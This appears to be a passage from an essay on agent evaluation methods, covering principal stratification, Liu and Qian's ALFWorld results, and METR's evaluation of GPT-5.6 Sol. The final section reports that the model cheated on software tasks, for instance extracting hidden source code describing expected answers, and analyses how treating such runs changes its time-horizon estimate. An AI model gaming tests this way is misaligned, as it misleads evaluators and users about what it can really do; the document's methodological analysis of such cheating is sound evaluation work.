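A stricter filter keeps only the tasks on which both agents reached the stage. In the example, these are the 50 easy tasks that the weak agent reached, of which it finished 45. The strong agent failed only five easy tasks in total, so it also finished at least 45 of these 50. The filter removes the reversal, but it also removes most of the difference between the agents. The strong agent completed 110 more tasks than the weak one, and at most five of those are in the shared set.

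The shared tasks form one group in a framework called principal stratification. Frangakis and Rubin (2002) developed it in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* to compare treatments when an event after treatment, such as survival, complicates the comparison. They group people by what would happen to them under each treatment. For two agents, the groups are the tasks that both would reach, that only the first would reach, that only the second would reach, and that neither would reach. A task's group does not depend on which agent actually runs on it, so a comparison within a group measures the causal effect of replacing one agent with the other, but only for that group.

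Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, illustrates the framework with an invented drug trial. The outcome is a quality-of-life score after two years, which exists only for patients who are still alive:

| Patients who would survive | Share | Average score with drug | Average score without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or without the drug | 20% | 900 | 700 |
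| Only with the drug | 40% | 600 | – |
| Only without the drug | 20% | – | 800 |
| In neither case | 20% | – | – |

The drug raises survival from 40% to 60%. It also adds 200 points to the scores of patients in the top row, the only ones who would have a score with or without it. But the average score of all survivors is 700 with the drug and 750 without it, so comparing survivors makes the drug look harmful. This happens mostly because the drug keeps alive many patients in poor health, much as the strong agent keeps hard tasks going until they reach the stage.

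A patient who has died has no quality-of-life score. Rubin objects to entering a zero, because that would mix facts with a judgement about how bad death is compared with a poor life. Scoring endpoint success requires no such judgement. An agent that never reaches the payment page has no finishing rate from that page, but it has not booked the flight, so an evaluator can count the episode as a failure.

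Evaluators can also identify the groups more easily than doctors can. A patient receives either the drug or the control treatment, so nobody observes what would have happened with the other. But an evaluator can run both agents on the same task repeatedly, which is necessary because an agent may reach the stage in one run and miss it in the next. Information recorded before the run can help too. In Rubin's example, the patients' health at the start of the trial is enough to tell the four groups apart. For agents, the equivalent might be the type of task or the length of its shortest solution. The number of actions an agent used would not work, because it depends partly on the agent's behavior.

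Liu and Qian note that even on shared tasks, two agents may reach the same point with different histories or different numbers of actions left. In the kitchen example, the SFT checkpoint took a detour, so it had fewer actions left when it reached the microwave. A difference in how often the agents finish from there would still reflect both their skill and the conditions in which each arrived.

Some evaluators want to compare agents only on tasks that both reach. A developer may need to know whether a new checkpoint has become worse at finishing tasks on which the old one already got far. This comparison is less useful to a buyer, who does not know in advance which tasks both agents would reach. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* reports that Stensrud and Dukes raise the same objection in medicine, where a doctor can't see which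 group a patient belongs to when choosing the treatment.

### The handoff results without the runs that never arrived

Liu and Qian tested how much leaving out episodes would change their ALFWorld result. The interaction between reacher and solver was 24.2 points when they kept every episode. It was −12.6 points (95% confidence interval −45.8 to 22.7) when they kept only the runs that came within two actions of success.

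The reached-only estimate is the RL solver's lead on the RL checkpoint's states (37.4 points) minus its lead on the SFT checkpoint's states (50.0 points), or −12.6 points. It leaves out the RL checkpoint's higher arrival rate, which made the interaction positive when every episode was counted.

The data are too thin to conclude from the reached-only interaction of −12.6 that the RL solver has less of an advantage on the RL checkpoint's states. The SFT checkpoint's 16 arrivals came from six of the 30 tasks, while the RL checkpoint's 99 came from 28. Liu and Qian also specified this analysis after seeing its point estimates, and they do not claim that the interaction is really negative. The evidence that the choice of episodes matters is somewhat stronger, since the two estimates differed by 36.8 points, with an interval from 7.3 to 68.6, but the late specification weakens this comparison too.

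Part of the negative estimate comes from comparing different kinds of task. The SFT checkpoint never arrived in tasks that involve cooling an object or putting away two objects, while the RL checkpoint arrived 35 times in them. The paper's figures for each task type imply that the RL solver led by only about 26 points on those 35 states. Excluding them raises the solver's lead on the RL checkpoint's states from 37.4 to 43.8 points and shrinks the reached-only estimate from −12.6 to about −6. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance, because the SFT checkpoint arrived only 16 times.

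### Runs in which the model cheats

Evaluators may also want to discard runs in which an agent breaks the rules. METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, faced this choice in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any public model it had tested in the same type of harness.

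METR wanted to measure a time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. At the 50% time horizon, the agent should succeed half the time. Unlike the horizon in the constant-error model, this one is measured in human working time rather than the agent's steps.

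METR runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The model's horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. For a strong model, the horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks. When METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 had an estimated human time of eight hours or more.

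The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on what METR did with the cheating runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these values a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval around 71 hours. The value of over 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

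One can read the 71 hours as another reached-only score, although METR does not describe the problem as selection. The model's behaviour determines which runs remain, and those runs may be unusual. As an invented example, suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly twice and cheating six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success.

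Each treatment measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes the task within the rules when it behaves as it did in the test, which is what matters to a user who would reject work done by cheating. This treatment keeps every started run, as endpoint success does, but it may underestimate the model's skill, because a model that copied the answer might have been able to find it itself.

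If cheating counts as success, the score measures how often the model satisfies the grader by any means. That can help in studying how well models exploit weaknesses in tests, but it is a poor guide to how well they do ordinary software work, where there is usually no hidden answer to extract.

If evaluators discard the runs where the model cheated, they measure how often it succeeds when it happens not to cheat. They might want to use this to estimate how often it would succeed if it could not cheat. In the invented example, that rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on what would have happened in the six discarded runs. The 50% estimate is correct only if the model would have succeeded in half of those runs. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the true rate is lower.

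The choice also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR judged between these estimates partly by using benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which led it to believe that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones on software and research tasks.

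An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do without cheating has to remove the opportunity and run the model again. METR had already changed or removed some tasks in January because they were easy to exploit. Closing a loophole changes the task in the same way for every model, but discarding runs removes the most data from the models that cheat most.
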